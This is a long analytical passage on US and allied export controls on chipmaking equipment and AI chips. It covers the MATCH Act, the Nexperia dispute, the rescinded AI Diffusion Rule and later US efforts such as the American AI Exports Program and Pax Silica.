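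Suppose a South Korean company and a Japanese company each want to sell an etching machine to one of those Chinese factories. The South Korean company needs an American licence because South Korea is not exempt, while the Japanese company needs only whatever licence Japan requires. If BIS ended Japan's exemption, the Japanese company would need an American licence too, even though its machine and Japanese law had not changed.

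The exemption rewarded the Netherlands and Japan by letting them make these decisions themselves. It was also a threat, because BIS had written the rule that would apply to their companies if it withdrew the exemption. In January 2025 the Dutch prime minister, Dick Schoof, said the two countries were "aligned" on China policy, but he expected Donald Trump to push as hard for restrictions on ASML as Biden had, according to Bloomberg's *Trump to Push Hard on ASML Export Controls, Dutch Premier Says* (2025).

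However, Washington rewarded the two countries with exemptions before they had matched its controls. McGuire says the Biden administration was still urging them to do more at the time. He wants BIS to suspend all 33 exemptions and restore each one once the country has equivalent controls, much as Washington did when it built the export-control coalition against Russia in 2022. That would give allies a stronger reason to act, but American chipmakers also need ASML's machines and would suffer in any dispute that disrupted the company.

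There is some evidence that the December rule worked where it applied. Toolmakers had been using overseas subsidiaries to sell equipment to some restricted Chinese factories without a licence. American toolmakers' sales to restricted factories slowed in the three months after BIS closed this loophole. But three months is a short time, and factories that had already stockpiled machines might have bought fewer anyway.

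### Servicing, components and other gaps

In November 2025 McGuire compared what American companies and their Dutch and Japanese competitors could still do in China. The table follows his account and adds the Dutch rule on spare parts.

| Activity in China | American companies | Dutch and Japanese companies |
|---|---|---|
| Selling machines needed for advanced chips | Blocked throughout China | Largely blocked, but some DUV machines allowed |
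| Selling other machines to advanced factories | Blocked | Largely allowed |
| Servicing machines in those factories | Blocked | Largely allowed, though the Dutch require licences for parts and software for restricted machines |
| Selling components to Chinese toolmakers | Blocked for most major toolmakers | Allowed unless specially designed for a machine restricted throughout China |

Servicing may matter as much as new sales, because China already has many machines. In 2024 it bought 90 DUV immersion machines from ASML, about 70% of the company's worldwide total, compared with 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022. McGuire says allied companies still have staff on site at SMIC and Huawei factories, and that China probably could not keep its DUV machines running without ASML's help. If he is right, a ban on servicing would reduce China's existing capacity. The Dutch licences for parts and software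 give the Dutch government some control over repairs, but they do not stop an engineer from visiting a factory to advise or adjust a machine.

Components matter more in the long run because China needs them to build its own chipmaking machines. In 2023 Chinese toolmakers held only 14% of their home market. A factory using only Chinese equipment could probably make only 90-nanometre chips, which first went on sale in 2004. But Chinese toolmakers can buy foreign components such as electrostatic chucks, which hold the wafer in place. The United States and Japan are the largest suppliers of these components, and many machines can use either country's, so when Washington stops an American supplier, a Japanese one can often take its place.

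American officials also prefer rules that cover all of China, because they can do little to track a machine once it arrives. According to the 2026 letter from members of Congress, inspections need Beijing's permission and can take weeks or months to arrange, and Chinese security personnel escort the inspectors. A machine that ASML sells legally to an ordinary factory could therefore end up in a restricted one without anyone outside China knowing.

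The letter urged the administration to give allies clear deadlines and then be prepared to close any remaining gaps itself, if necessary by banning American components in the most important machines bound for China. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would set a deadline of 150 days. In November 2026 the Dutch trade minister said the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*).

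### How much the companies sell to China

The Dutch and Japanese governments have good commercial reasons to leave some of these gaps open. In 2024 China provided as much as 44% of Tokyo Electron's revenue and 36% of ASML's, according to Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025). These sales were worth more than $5.5 billion to Tokyo Electron and $11.5 billion to ASML. The American company Applied Materials also earned 36% of its revenue in China, so the United States was asking allies for stricter controls while its own industry still depended heavily on Chinese customers.

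ASML has since become less dependent on China. China's share of ASML's revenue fell to 27% in 2025, according to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*. Zhang (2026) reported in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* that the company expected about 20% in 2026. These figures don't show how much the export controls achieved, because Chinese customers had bought heavily in advance and the boom in AI chips increased sales elsewhere. But as China's share falls, the Dutch have less to lose from further restrictions.

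The best evidence that allied companies gained from American restrictions comes from a congressional investigation. China spent $38 billion with the five big toolmakers in 2024, 66% more than in 2022, according to ARY News' *US lawmakers call for broader ban on chipmaking tool sales to China*. Between 2022 and 2024, ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled their revenue from Chinese companies that American firms could not freely supply, while their total revenue from China rose by only about 50%. The investigators did not allege that any toolmaker had broken the law, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Selling the Forges of the Future* (2025).

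McGuire treats this growth as evidence of backfilling. That is plausible for Tokyo Electron, which competes with American firms, but less convincing for ASML, because no American company makes comparable lithography machines. Chinese factories had always needed to import such machines, and much of ASML's growth probably came from factories buying them before new rules could block the sales.

China is also trying to buy less foreign chipmaking equipment. In December 2025 it introduced a rule requiring chip factories to buy at least half their equipment from domestic suppliers, according to CSIS. Chinese lithography makers meet only about 1% of the country's needs, so ASML will be harder to replace than Tokyo Electron. Both companies risk losing Chinese customers even if their governments refuse further American requests.

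### China's retaliation and the Nexperia dispute

China threatened the Netherlands and Japan when they announced their controls in 2023. Its ambassador in The Hague said China "won't just swallow this". But China aimed most of its early measures at the United States, including a complaint to the World Trade Organization and a cybersecurity review of the American memory maker Micron. The Netherlands' most damaging dispute with China began in 2025 and concerned a company that does not make chipmaking equipment.

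Nexperia, based in Nijmegen, makes large numbers of basic components, such as transistors, that carmakers use throughout their vehicles. It belongs to the Chinese company Wingtech, which BIS put on the Entity List in December 2024. At first the listing did not cover Nexperia because it was a separate company. In September 2025 BIS adopted its affiliates rule, which automatically extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms.

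The Dutch had known for months that this might happen. At a meeting on 12 June, State Department officials told them that Nexperia's chief executive, Wingtech founder Zhang Xuezheng, would almost certainly "have to be replaced to qualify for the exemption", according to court papers quoted by ABC17 News. On 30 September, one day after it became clear that the rule would cover Nexperia, Dutch economics minister Vincent Karremans invoked a 1952 emergency law to keep the company's production available to Europe (van Gerven, 2025, *Dutch government intervened to safeguard continuity of Nexperia*). A week later, an Amsterdam court suspended Zhang after a petition from the company's management.

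Karremans denied that any foreign country had put pressure on him. This is hard to accept in full given the June meeting, but the Dutch also had their own reasons to act. Managers at Nexperia had been trying since 2023 to make the company less dependent on China, with the economics ministry's support. Zhang had also ordered Nexperia to buy $200 million of silicon wafers from another of his companies, about three times what it needed, according to DutchNews.nl's *US officials had warned about “problematic” Nexperia in June* (2025). The government said it acted because Zhang was improperly moving assets, money and technology abroad.

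The American rule may also have contributed to the conduct that alarmed the Dutch. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* summarises a later ruling in which the judges found indications that Zhang, under the threat of sanctions, had changed the company's strategy without consultation. The judges made their decisions independently of Karremans's order. The rule probably explains the timing of the Dutch action better than it explains their distrust of Zhang.

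China responded by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, where the company did much of its assembly work. Carmakers in Europe feared that production would stop, and Honda shut down facilities in Mexico. China could hurt the Netherlands and its trading partners without cutting off any advanced technology, because one missing inexpensive part can keep a car from being finished.

The United States and China then settled much of the matter between themselves. Under a trade truce, the United States suspended the affiliates rule for a year from 10 November 2025, six weeks after the Dutch intervened, and China promised to let Nexperia's exports resume. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, according to the Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025). By then the Netherlands had suffered Chinese retaliation for acting on a problem that the affiliates rule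 had made urgent.

The truce did not end the dispute at Nexperia. Its Chinese operations broke with the rest of the group, and in early 2026 the Amsterdam court kept Zhang suspended and ordered an investigation. By the start of September a Chinese court had ordered a freeze on about 2.14 billion yuan of assets belonging to Nexperia and a related company, according to a Wingtech filing reported by the state newspaper Global Times in *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (2026). By November Nexperia was seeking $2 billion in damages from Wingtech and three other defendants, Li (2026) reported in *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*.

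The affiliates rule is still suspended in December 2026. Its one-year pause was due to end on 9 November, but BIS extended it to 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) linked the extension to the truce with China. Wingtech remains on the Entity List. If the suspension ends, the rule will probably cover Nexperia again, because Wingtech's subsidiary still owns the shares, even though the Dutch court transferred control of them to an administrator. The court-appointed officials plan to ask investors whether they would buy a stake, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Selling a majority could take the company outside the rule, but Wingtech is still fighting in court to regain control.

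## The MATCH Act: a deadline in US law for allied export controls

Since 2022 American officials have asked the Netherlands and Japan to close the gaps in their controls on chipmaking equipment, and both governments have been able to delay part of their response. The MATCH Act, introduced on 2 April 2026 by Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington state, would set a deadline for allied governments to adopt controls equivalent to the American ones. If they missed it, US officials would have to apply American law to those countries' machines. On 8 December 2026 the act was part of the annual defence bill before Congress but not yet law.

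### The timetable in the original bill

The original text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) would first require the Commerce and State Departments to identify, within 60 days of the act becoming law, the machines and the Chinese factories to restrict. A machine or component would qualify if China and other "countries of concern" do not make a comparable product in large numbers. The text already lists every immersion DUV lithography machine and several types of etching and deposition equipment. The factories would include those that make advanced chips and any that belong to companies such as Huawei and SMIC. Factories that foreign companies already own and run in China would be exempt.

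American officials would start talks with allied governments at once, without waiting for the lists. They would ask them to refuse licences for the listed machines anywhere in China, and to ban nearly all chipmaking goods and servicing for the listed factories. The requests would go to any country that makes listed equipment or components for it, which could include Germany, where Zeiss makes optics for ASML, as well as the Netherlands and Japan.

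After 90 days, officials would tell Congress which governments had agreed and what incentives might persuade the others. After 150 days, they would have to certify that every supplier country had adopted the controls, or name those that had not. If they named any, they would have to issue regulations covering equipment from those countries. Officials could claim authority over the foreign machines or forbid the use of American components in them. As in the American rule of December 2024, a single chip made with American tools would be enough to bring a machine under US authority. In effect, a country that missed the deadline would lose its exemption from the 2024 rule.

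Suppose ASML wants to sell an immersion DUV machine to a Chinese factory that makes ordinary chips for cars. The Dutch government can currently grant a licence. Under the bill, if it did not start refusing such licences before the deadline, ASML would also need an American licence, which BIS would refuse. The sale would probably fail either way, so the Dutch decision would mainly determine which government blocked it.

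Under the bill, US officials could lift the American rules for a country that later adopted equivalent controls, but would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the country had materially weakened its controls. The act would expire after five years.

### What Congress softened

The bill alarmed both American and foreign equipment makers because it added new restrictions for everyone, rather than only holding allies to existing American ones. Within two weeks, Baumgartner had prepared a narrower version that kept the countrywide restriction on ASML's immersion machines, according to Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* (2026). The table compares the original bill with the text he offered in committee, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026).

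| Provision | Introduced on 2 April | Committee text of 20 April |
|---|---|---|
| Time to list machines and factories | 60 days | 90 days |
| Deadline for allied controls | 150 days | 240 days |
| Longest possible extension | 90 days | 60 days |
| Sales to listed factories | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing in listed factories | Policy of denial | Licence required |
| Huawei's factories | All listed | Listed if they make advanced chips or chipmaking equipment |
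| Cryogenic etching machines | Restricted throughout China | No new countrywide restriction |

In December, news reports still gave the deadline as 150 days, but the House texts had used 240 since April. The cuts also helped a US company, since the change on cryogenic etching benefited Lam Research in California as well as Tokyo Electron.

Servicing was probably the largest concession. Both texts define it to include repairs, software updates, training and remote advice as well as visits by engineers. The original would therefore have closed the gap that the Dutch rules leave for visiting engineers. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* says the bill's greatest potential lies in restricting servicing, and cites some experts who think the machines would all stop working within a year without the toolmakers' help. Nobody has tested this forecast, and Chinese engineers would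 have a strong incentive to learn to service the machines themselves.

Under the committee text, officials could approve servicing case by case. They would have to review servicing applications under "the same standard", which could mean the presumption of denial that applies to sales, or only that Washington and its allies must treat applications alike. A lenient administration could use the second reading to keep many of China's existing machines running.

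In June Baumgartner offered another version as an amendment to the House defence bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) kept the 240 days but required officials to consult allies when drawing up the lists. It also let officials keep their certifications to Congress confidential. Confidentiality could matter a good deal, because the Dutch and Japanese preferred not to publish their 2023 understanding with Washington. An ally could tighten its licensing quietly, and American officials could certify the change without announcing it to Beijing.

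### From committee to the defence bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee took up the bill on 22 April, according to BillTrack50's *HR8170*, and advanced it with bipartisan support. Its backers then tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act. Congress has passed this defence bill every year for more than six decades, so a measure included in it has a much better chance of becoming law than a standalone bill.

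The defence bill was unusually contentious in 2026. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, a news report of 15 July, said that senior senators planned to add the MATCH Act and two other chip measures to the Senate version. Democrats had just blocked debate on that version, mainly because of the war in Iran. A week later the House passed its own bill by 216 votes to 212 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Most Democrats voted against it because of the war, so the narrow result is a poor measure of support for chip controls.

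In late November, Congress was still negotiating the MATCH Act's wording and its place in the final bill. Early on 8 December, *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026), an article on the Dutch technology news site IO+, reported that Democratic senator Ruben Gallego thought the proposal was too broad and warned that it might slip to the following year if Congress could not amend it in time.

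The bill text released later that day superseded his warning. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) is time-stamped 5:30 p.m. in Washington, about 14 hours after the IO+ article appeared. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the bill includes the MATCH Act. They expected a House vote as early as that week. The Senate would also have to pass the bill, and the president would have to sign it.

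Chris McGuire, the former official who had urged Congress to press allies harder, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the final version was softer than the original but would still ban the use of American technology in several critical machines that companies can now sell to China. Their report does not give the deadline or the terms on servicing, so the final deadline may differ from the 240 days in the earlier House texts.

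### The sponsors' case

The sponsors argue that the current controls put American companies at a disadvantage. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican, said that American restrictions on chipmaking equipment are stronger than those of close allies and that this "puts American companies last", according to the Office of Senator Ricketts (2026). The growth in allied companies' sales to restricted Chinese customers lends his claim some support, though more in Tokyo Electron's case than in ASML's.

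Ricketts also objected to restricting companies by name, because Beijing can use front companies to get around the list. Lawmakers worry that machines bought for older factories will end up in advanced ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology*. Countrywide controls would deal with both problems. Allies see them as excessive because they would also block sales to factories that make nothing more advanced than chips for washing machines.

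Supporters can also point to years of slow diplomacy. The first Dutch and Japanese rules took effect nine to eleven months after the American ones, and after four years there were still gaps in the controls on servicing and components. Reuters noted that the Trump administration had itself held back new controls and loosened those on AI chips. Some members of Congress therefore wanted a law that would bind Washington as well as its allies.

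This argument has supporters on both the left and the right. The Senate sponsors include the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, and fellow Democrat Andy Kim, who stressed that the bill reinforces diplomacy, according to Senate Democrats. American Compass and two other conservative groups urged House leaders to keep stronger chip controls in the final defence bill.

But equal terms would not necessarily increase American toolmakers' earnings. If the Dutch and Japanese adopted the American rules, an American company would stop losing restricted orders to foreign competitors, but it would not win those orders back. It could also lose sales under any new countrywide restriction. The main commercial gain would be that foreign competitors would have less revenue from China to spend on research.

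### Dutch, European and Chinese objections

The Dutch government formally rejected the bill in November, citing sovereignty and the economic risks for ASML, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* that the government told Politico the bill's reach over ASML's sales was unacceptable between partners. The Netherlands already requires licences for ASML's immersion machines, so its dispute with Washington is less about whether to control them than about how strictly to decide licence applications and who should decide them.

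IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimated that the bill put up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk. ASML's total sales in 2025 were about $38 billion, according to Manufacturing Dive, and $9 billion would be most of what it sold in China that year. A Taiwanese news report, *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026), cites a smaller estimate from JPMorgan of 10% of expected revenue in 2028. JPMorgan's figure seems more plausible for the softened bill, because ASML could still sell China less advanced machines. But few governments would let a foreign legislature impose even that loss on their most valuable technology company.

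ASML argues that a blockade would speed up China's development of its own machines, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026). The argument has some merit, because a Chinese factory that cannot buy from ASML has a strong reason to finance a local competitor. But Beijing's quota for domestic equipment already pushes factories toward local suppliers, so the bill would add to an existing effort.

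Dutch ministers have fought the bill mainly in Washington. By June they had made two trips there in a short period, and the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, left one meeting visibly irritated, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). He planned to return on 9 and 10 December. Dutch MPs backed the government, and some wanted European measures to protect companies such as ASML.

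The European Commission and EU trade ministers also objected. Maroš Šefčovič, the trade commissioner, said allies should agree on export controls through consultation and not impose them on one another. According to 葉, a senior European official said the White House had answered such complaints by describing the bill as Congress's own initiative. Japan's government appears to have protested much less in public, although the bill also threatens sales by Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon.

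Reuters reported in April that China's embassy in Washington had accused the United States of coercing other countries into a "technological blockade". The embassy promised to protect Chinese interests but did not threaten a specific measure. After the Nexperia dispute, the Dutch have reason to take even a general warning seriously.

### The AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act

The defence bill also contains two measures on AI chips. All three gained momentum after lawmakers began examining Nvidia's connections to Megaspeed, a company at the centre of a smuggling controversy.

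The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress power over exports of advanced AI chips to China and other countries of concern. McGuire said the final bill would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. It would also require licences for remote access to AI chips, which BIS had begun to require by regulation in November. The act would not require third countries to pass laws, but a data-centre company in Malaysia, for example, might need American permission to rent chips to a Chinese customer. BIS could no longer drop that requirement by itself. The act would partly address the complaint that Washington asks others to police chips while selling powerful ones to China, but it might not stop sales of the H200, because that chip belongs to an earlier generation than Blackwell.

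The Chip Security Act would require companies to track their AI chips abroad. The version that the House committee passed in March would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips (Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). This could be software that checks a chip's location or a periodic inspection of the data centre. Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, sensibly argues that inspections need to be unannounced, because a smuggler with notice could rearrange the evidence. Although the legal duty falls on companies, the checks would take place in other countries, so governments in the Gulf or Southeast Asia would have to tolerate American-ordered monitoring inside data centres that they may regard as national infrastructure.

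### Would a deadline help American negotiators?

A deadline helps if allies have been delaying because they lose nothing by waiting. At present, every month without an agreement is another month of sales to China for ASML and Tokyo Electron. Under the MATCH Act, those sales would probably end even if the allies refused to agree. American diplomats could also truthfully say that Congress had left them no choice, which is often a strong position in a negotiation. An ally that agreed would also keep control of its own licensing, which the Dutch valued in 2024.

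But the same reasoning gives the Dutch a motive to let the deadline pass. If Washington imposes the controls, the Dutch would lose authority over the licences, but they could tell Beijing that they objected to the end and might escape some of the retaliation they could face for adopting the controls themselves. The American rules would then stop many machines without the allied cooperation named in the bill's title, and Washington would still need Dutch help to find out what ASML's engineers were doing in China.

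After the three governments reached their understanding in January 2023, Japan needed about six months to bring its rules into force and the Netherlands about seven. The original 150-day deadline would therefore have been too short even for governments that had already agreed. With 240 days, governments could probably write the rules if they settled the terms within a few weeks. But every extra month gives Chinese factories more time to stockpile. The bill therefore requires officials who want an extension to explain how they have tried to prevent stockpiling.

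American negotiators would keep some room to bargain. They could accept different allied rules that had the same practical effect, offer incentives, and grant one extension to a country that was making verifiable progress. But they could not accept a partial deal, such as tight controls on new machines in return for continued servicing without licences. Past agreements with the Netherlands and Japan were nearly all partial deals like this. The committee text also bars officials from using the extension to let allies adopt weaker controls.

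The bill would also limit the president's freedom to bargain with Beijing. In 2025, Washington suspended its affiliates rule as part of a trade truce, soon after the Dutch had acted on the problem the rule created at Nexperia. An ally may be more willing to restrict its companies if US law prevents the president from trading away the matching US restrictions a few months later. But CEPA, a Washington think tank, doubts that European governments share the American view of the threat, since Russia worries them more than China does and Washington has spent the past year disparaging NATO. A deadline cannot change how those governments see the threat, and it may confirm the suspicion that the United States treats its allies as suppliers to be managed.

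So far the threat has moved much of the bargaining to Congress. Between April and December, allied governments and toolmakers on both sides of the Atlantic lobbied against the bill, and the House texts gave them 90 more days and removed the outright ban on servicing. Neither the Netherlands nor Japan is known to have adopted a new control in return. If the bill passes, it will probably give American negotiators more leverage, especially over new machines that depend on American parts, though its backers have already given up some of that leverage to move it through Congress.

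## The AI Diffusion Rule and the deals that replaced it

Only a few countries make chipmaking equipment, but almost every country wants AI chips, so Washington has bargaining power nearly everywhere. On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to set terms for the whole world in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), commonly called the AI Diffusion Rule.

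Under the rule, buyers worldwide could get more Nvidia chips if they committed to stronger security measures and limited their ties to China. BIS published how many chips they could buy at each level of commitment. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May, two days before companies had to comply with it. Since then, Washington has mostly negotiated access with one country or one company at a time.

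### Three groups of countries

Before the AI Diffusion Rule, a company in Poland or Malaysia could buy any number of American AI chips without a licence. The United States required licences mainly for China and other countries under American arms embargoes, and for some countries in the Middle East and Central Asia. The rule required a licence for every destination, with exceptions that depended on the country.

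Eighteen allies kept almost unlimited access to advanced chips: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. Companies based there needed no licence if they promised not to pass the chips to outsiders or rent outsiders enough computing power to train the most advanced models. Licence applications for exports to China, Russia, Iran and about 20 other embargoed places still faced a presumption of denial.

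All other countries went into a middle group with limits on how much computing power they could import. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* points out that this put India, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland in the same group as Yemen.

BIS reasoned that training the most advanced models takes very large clusters of chips, while ordinary commercial and scientific work does not. It wanted the largest clusters to be in the United States and allied countries, where it thought diversion and misuse were less likely. It therefore set the highest limits for companies from the middle group so that their clusters would be about 12 months behind those it expected the leading developers to need.

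The rule also controlled model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone with a copy can run the model. Exporting the weights of a model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations would generally need a licence, unless the developer had published them. Foreign customers could still use American models over the internet without new restrictions.

### How the cap comes to 50,000 chips

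BIS expressed the limits in total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The rule covered any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, along with some weaker ones.

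Each middle-group country could import 790 million TPP in total from 2025 to 2027, equivalent to 50,000 H100s at 15,800 TPP each. CSIS used a slightly more precise TPP figure for the chip and got 49,901 H100s, which it estimated would cost about $1.25 billion.

The same allowance would cover only about 22,000 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, or 13,200 GB300s. Fewer of the newer chips can do the same amount of work, although CSIS describes this as a shrinking cap. But a country with a fixed allowance until the end of 2027 would still have fallen further behind leading developers, which BIS noted were increasing the scale of their training several-fold each year.

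### Ways to get more chips

The national cap applied only to ordinary licences. The table shows the other ways to bring chips into a middle-group country.

| Route | Limit in the rule | Approximate number of H100s | Counted towards the national cap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders | 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year | 1,700 | No |
| Ordinary licences | 790 million TPP per country, 2025–27 | 50,000 | Yes |
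| Ordinary licences after a government security arrangement | Up to 1.58 billion TPP per country | 100,000 | Yes |
| Approved national operator | 633 million TPP per company per country in early 2025, rising to 5.06 billion in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 | No |
| Approved global operator | 7% of the company's computing power in any one middle-group country, 25% in all of them together | Depends on the company | No |

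Small chip orders needed no licence, only notice to BIS. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said that most orders, including those from universities and hospitals, were this small.

Only companies based in the United States or the 18 allies could apply for global approval. Companies from the middle group could apply for national approval, one country at a time. Applicants for either had to meet standards for cybersecurity, staff vetting and record-keeping. They also had to give BIS a plan for limiting Chinese equipment in their data centres and supply chains, according to *Silent Saboteurs*, an analysis for the research firm Rhodium Group (Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen, 2025).

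Suppose an American cloud company with global approval owned the equivalent of one million H100s. It could install up to 70,000 in Poland, more than the country's entire national cap, and they would not count against that cap. It could install no more than 250,000 in all middle-group countries combined, and it would have to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. A Polish company with national approval could install about 100,000 in Poland by the end of 2025.

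The national cap would therefore have mainly limited companies that could not or would not meet the American conditions. A middle-group country could still have had plenty of computing power, but American companies would probably have owned much of it, since they already had the staff and systems that approval required.

A government could double its national cap, from 50,000 chips to 100,000, by signing an arrangement with Washington. The White House said these arrangements would align the country with the United States on export controls, clean energy and technology security. But the rule gave no way to move from the middle group to the group of close allies, as Goujon and colleagues noted. A government that did everything Washington asked would still be capped, while close allies such as Belgium and Ireland could import as many chips as they liked.

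### Objections from governments, Nvidia and other critics

The rule split the European Union, placing ten member states among the 18 allies and 17 in the middle group, although goods and companies move freely within the bloc. The European Commission publicly objected to the different treatment. CSIS expected Poland and the Baltic states to be especially bitter, as they had strongly supported American security policy after Russia invaded Ukraine. India and Israel also complained, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025).

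The uniform cap also gave India, with more than 1.4 billion people, the same allowance as Malta, with about half a million. Carnegie thought that 50,000 chips would cover a good deal of commercial use in most countries, but that India would soon reach the limit.

The rule would have eased controls on some middle-group countries, however. Buyers in the Gulf and Central Asia had needed a licence for any advanced AI chip since 2023, and the rule would have let them make small purchases without one.

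Nvidia, which stood to lose sales, attacked the rule as soon as it appeared. Its trade association, the Semiconductor Industry Association, told BIS that the rule was "poorly calibrated" and would put a country-by-country quota on mainstream products (SIA (2025)). CSIS expected the American cloud company Oracle to exceed the rule's 7% limit for a single country with its planned $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia.

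Other critics thought the rule would push buyers towards China. The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) argued that the rule would create a two-tier world and might backfire. Huawei's limited output made a shift to China unlikely in the short run, but CSIS worried that middle-group countries would gradually build less advanced AI industries of their own to avoid depending on Washington.

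CSIS also thought the rule gave developers an incentive to publish model weights. A foreign developer that used American chips to train a very powerful model would need permission to export the weights unless it released them publicly. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek were already leading contributors of open models, so the rule could have strengthened the part of the AI industry where China was most competitive.

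### The case for the rule

The best argument for a worldwide rule was that smugglers shift to other countries when one region is restricted, so covering every country would leave them fewer places to go. Carnegie noted that after the United States restricted chip sales to the Middle East and Central Asia in 2023, partly to prevent diversion to China, smuggling appeared in Southeast Asia. If Washington restricted Southeast Asia too, Carnegie expected smuggling to move again, perhaps to India or Latin America.

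Carnegie still found weaknesses, including that a smuggler could set up several shell companies and have each buy 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. It proposed lowering the exemption to about 300 chips, adding the rest of the EU, Israel and Switzerland to the favoured group, and giving other countries a way to join.

Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) called the rule essential to competing with China and curbing smuggling. Anthropic, an American AI developer, had a commercial interest in limiting foreign rivals' access to chips, though later smuggling estimates support its concern. In its comment, CNAS (2025) warned that even a short pause in controls could lead to stockpiling. It also acknowledged that the rule's complexity had worried foreign partners, and urged BIS not to write rules it could not enforce.

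Defenders of the rule could also point out that it would have changed little for the industry as a whole. According to data CSIS cites, more than half of the world's AI data-centre capacity was already in the United States, and over three quarters was in the United States and the 18 allies combined. CSIS answered that telling countries they were unlikely to lead in AI is very different from forbidding them to try.

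### The rescission of May 2025

On 13 May 2025 BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule and told its enforcement officials to ignore it. It promised a formal notice and a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. BIS argued that the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. President Trump began a visit to the Gulf the same day and announced agreements on AI chips during the trip.

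The administration was slower to remove the rule from the regulations. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025), a copy of the official text, still showed the country lists in late July, but listed no governments that had earned a higher cap. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) allowed case-by-case licences for H200 sales to China by amending a paragraph that the Diffusion Rule had rewritten. Foreign buyers therefore had to know which parts of the published regulations BIS was enforcing.

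After the rescission, most middle-group countries could again buy the chips without a licence. The Gulf states and other countries that had needed licences since 2023 still needed them, which gave Washington the most leverage over some of the world's richest buyers. The administration used that leverage to negotiate separately with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Elsewhere it had to use other forms of leverage, such as tariffs in its October 2025 trade agreements with Malaysia and other Asian governments.

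The Congressional Research Service noted that the rescission also ended planned limits on Chinese companies' use of data centres in third countries. BIS did not restrict this remote access again until November 2026, 18 months later.

### The American AI Exports Program

The administration also began to promote American AI abroad. In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, to encourage other countries to adopt American technology and standards. The Commerce Department launched the American AI Exports Program that October to carry out the order. One aim was to reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries, according to *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*, a summary by the law firm Baker Botts.

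Under the programme, groups of American companies offer packages that combine chips, data storage, models, security and applications. Commerce invited proposals for 90 days from 1 April 2026, according to *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai. Some groups would keep a complete package permanently on offer, while others could form for a single deal and supply only what that buyer needed.

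Unlike the Diffusion Rule, the programme doesn't limit how much a country can buy, though exporters still need any licences that apply to a package's contents. It could still help Washington keep Huawei out of foreign data centres, because a government that buys a complete American package has less reason to buy Huawei's chips and would find it expensive to switch later. But the programme offers little to a government that wants to run its own AI industry, which was one of the main complaints about the Diffusion Rule.

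### Pax Silica

The State Department organised a broader grouping, Pax Silica, to strengthen the supply chains behind AI. The United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea signed its founding declaration in December 2025. The Netherlands and Taiwan, where ASML and TSMC are based, were not among the first seven signatories.

The Pax Silica declaration commits its signatories to coordinate their economic security policies and cooperate on supply chains. This cooperation covers critical minerals, energy, chips, manufacturing, logistics and AI infrastructure. The State Department said the grouping aimed to reduce "coercive dependencies", protect the materials and abilities that AI relies on, and let member countries develop and use the technology at scale (Lokmat Times, *US forms Pax Silica with allies*). It also said the grouping was "not about isolating others"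 (The Tribune, *US forms Pax Silica with allies*).
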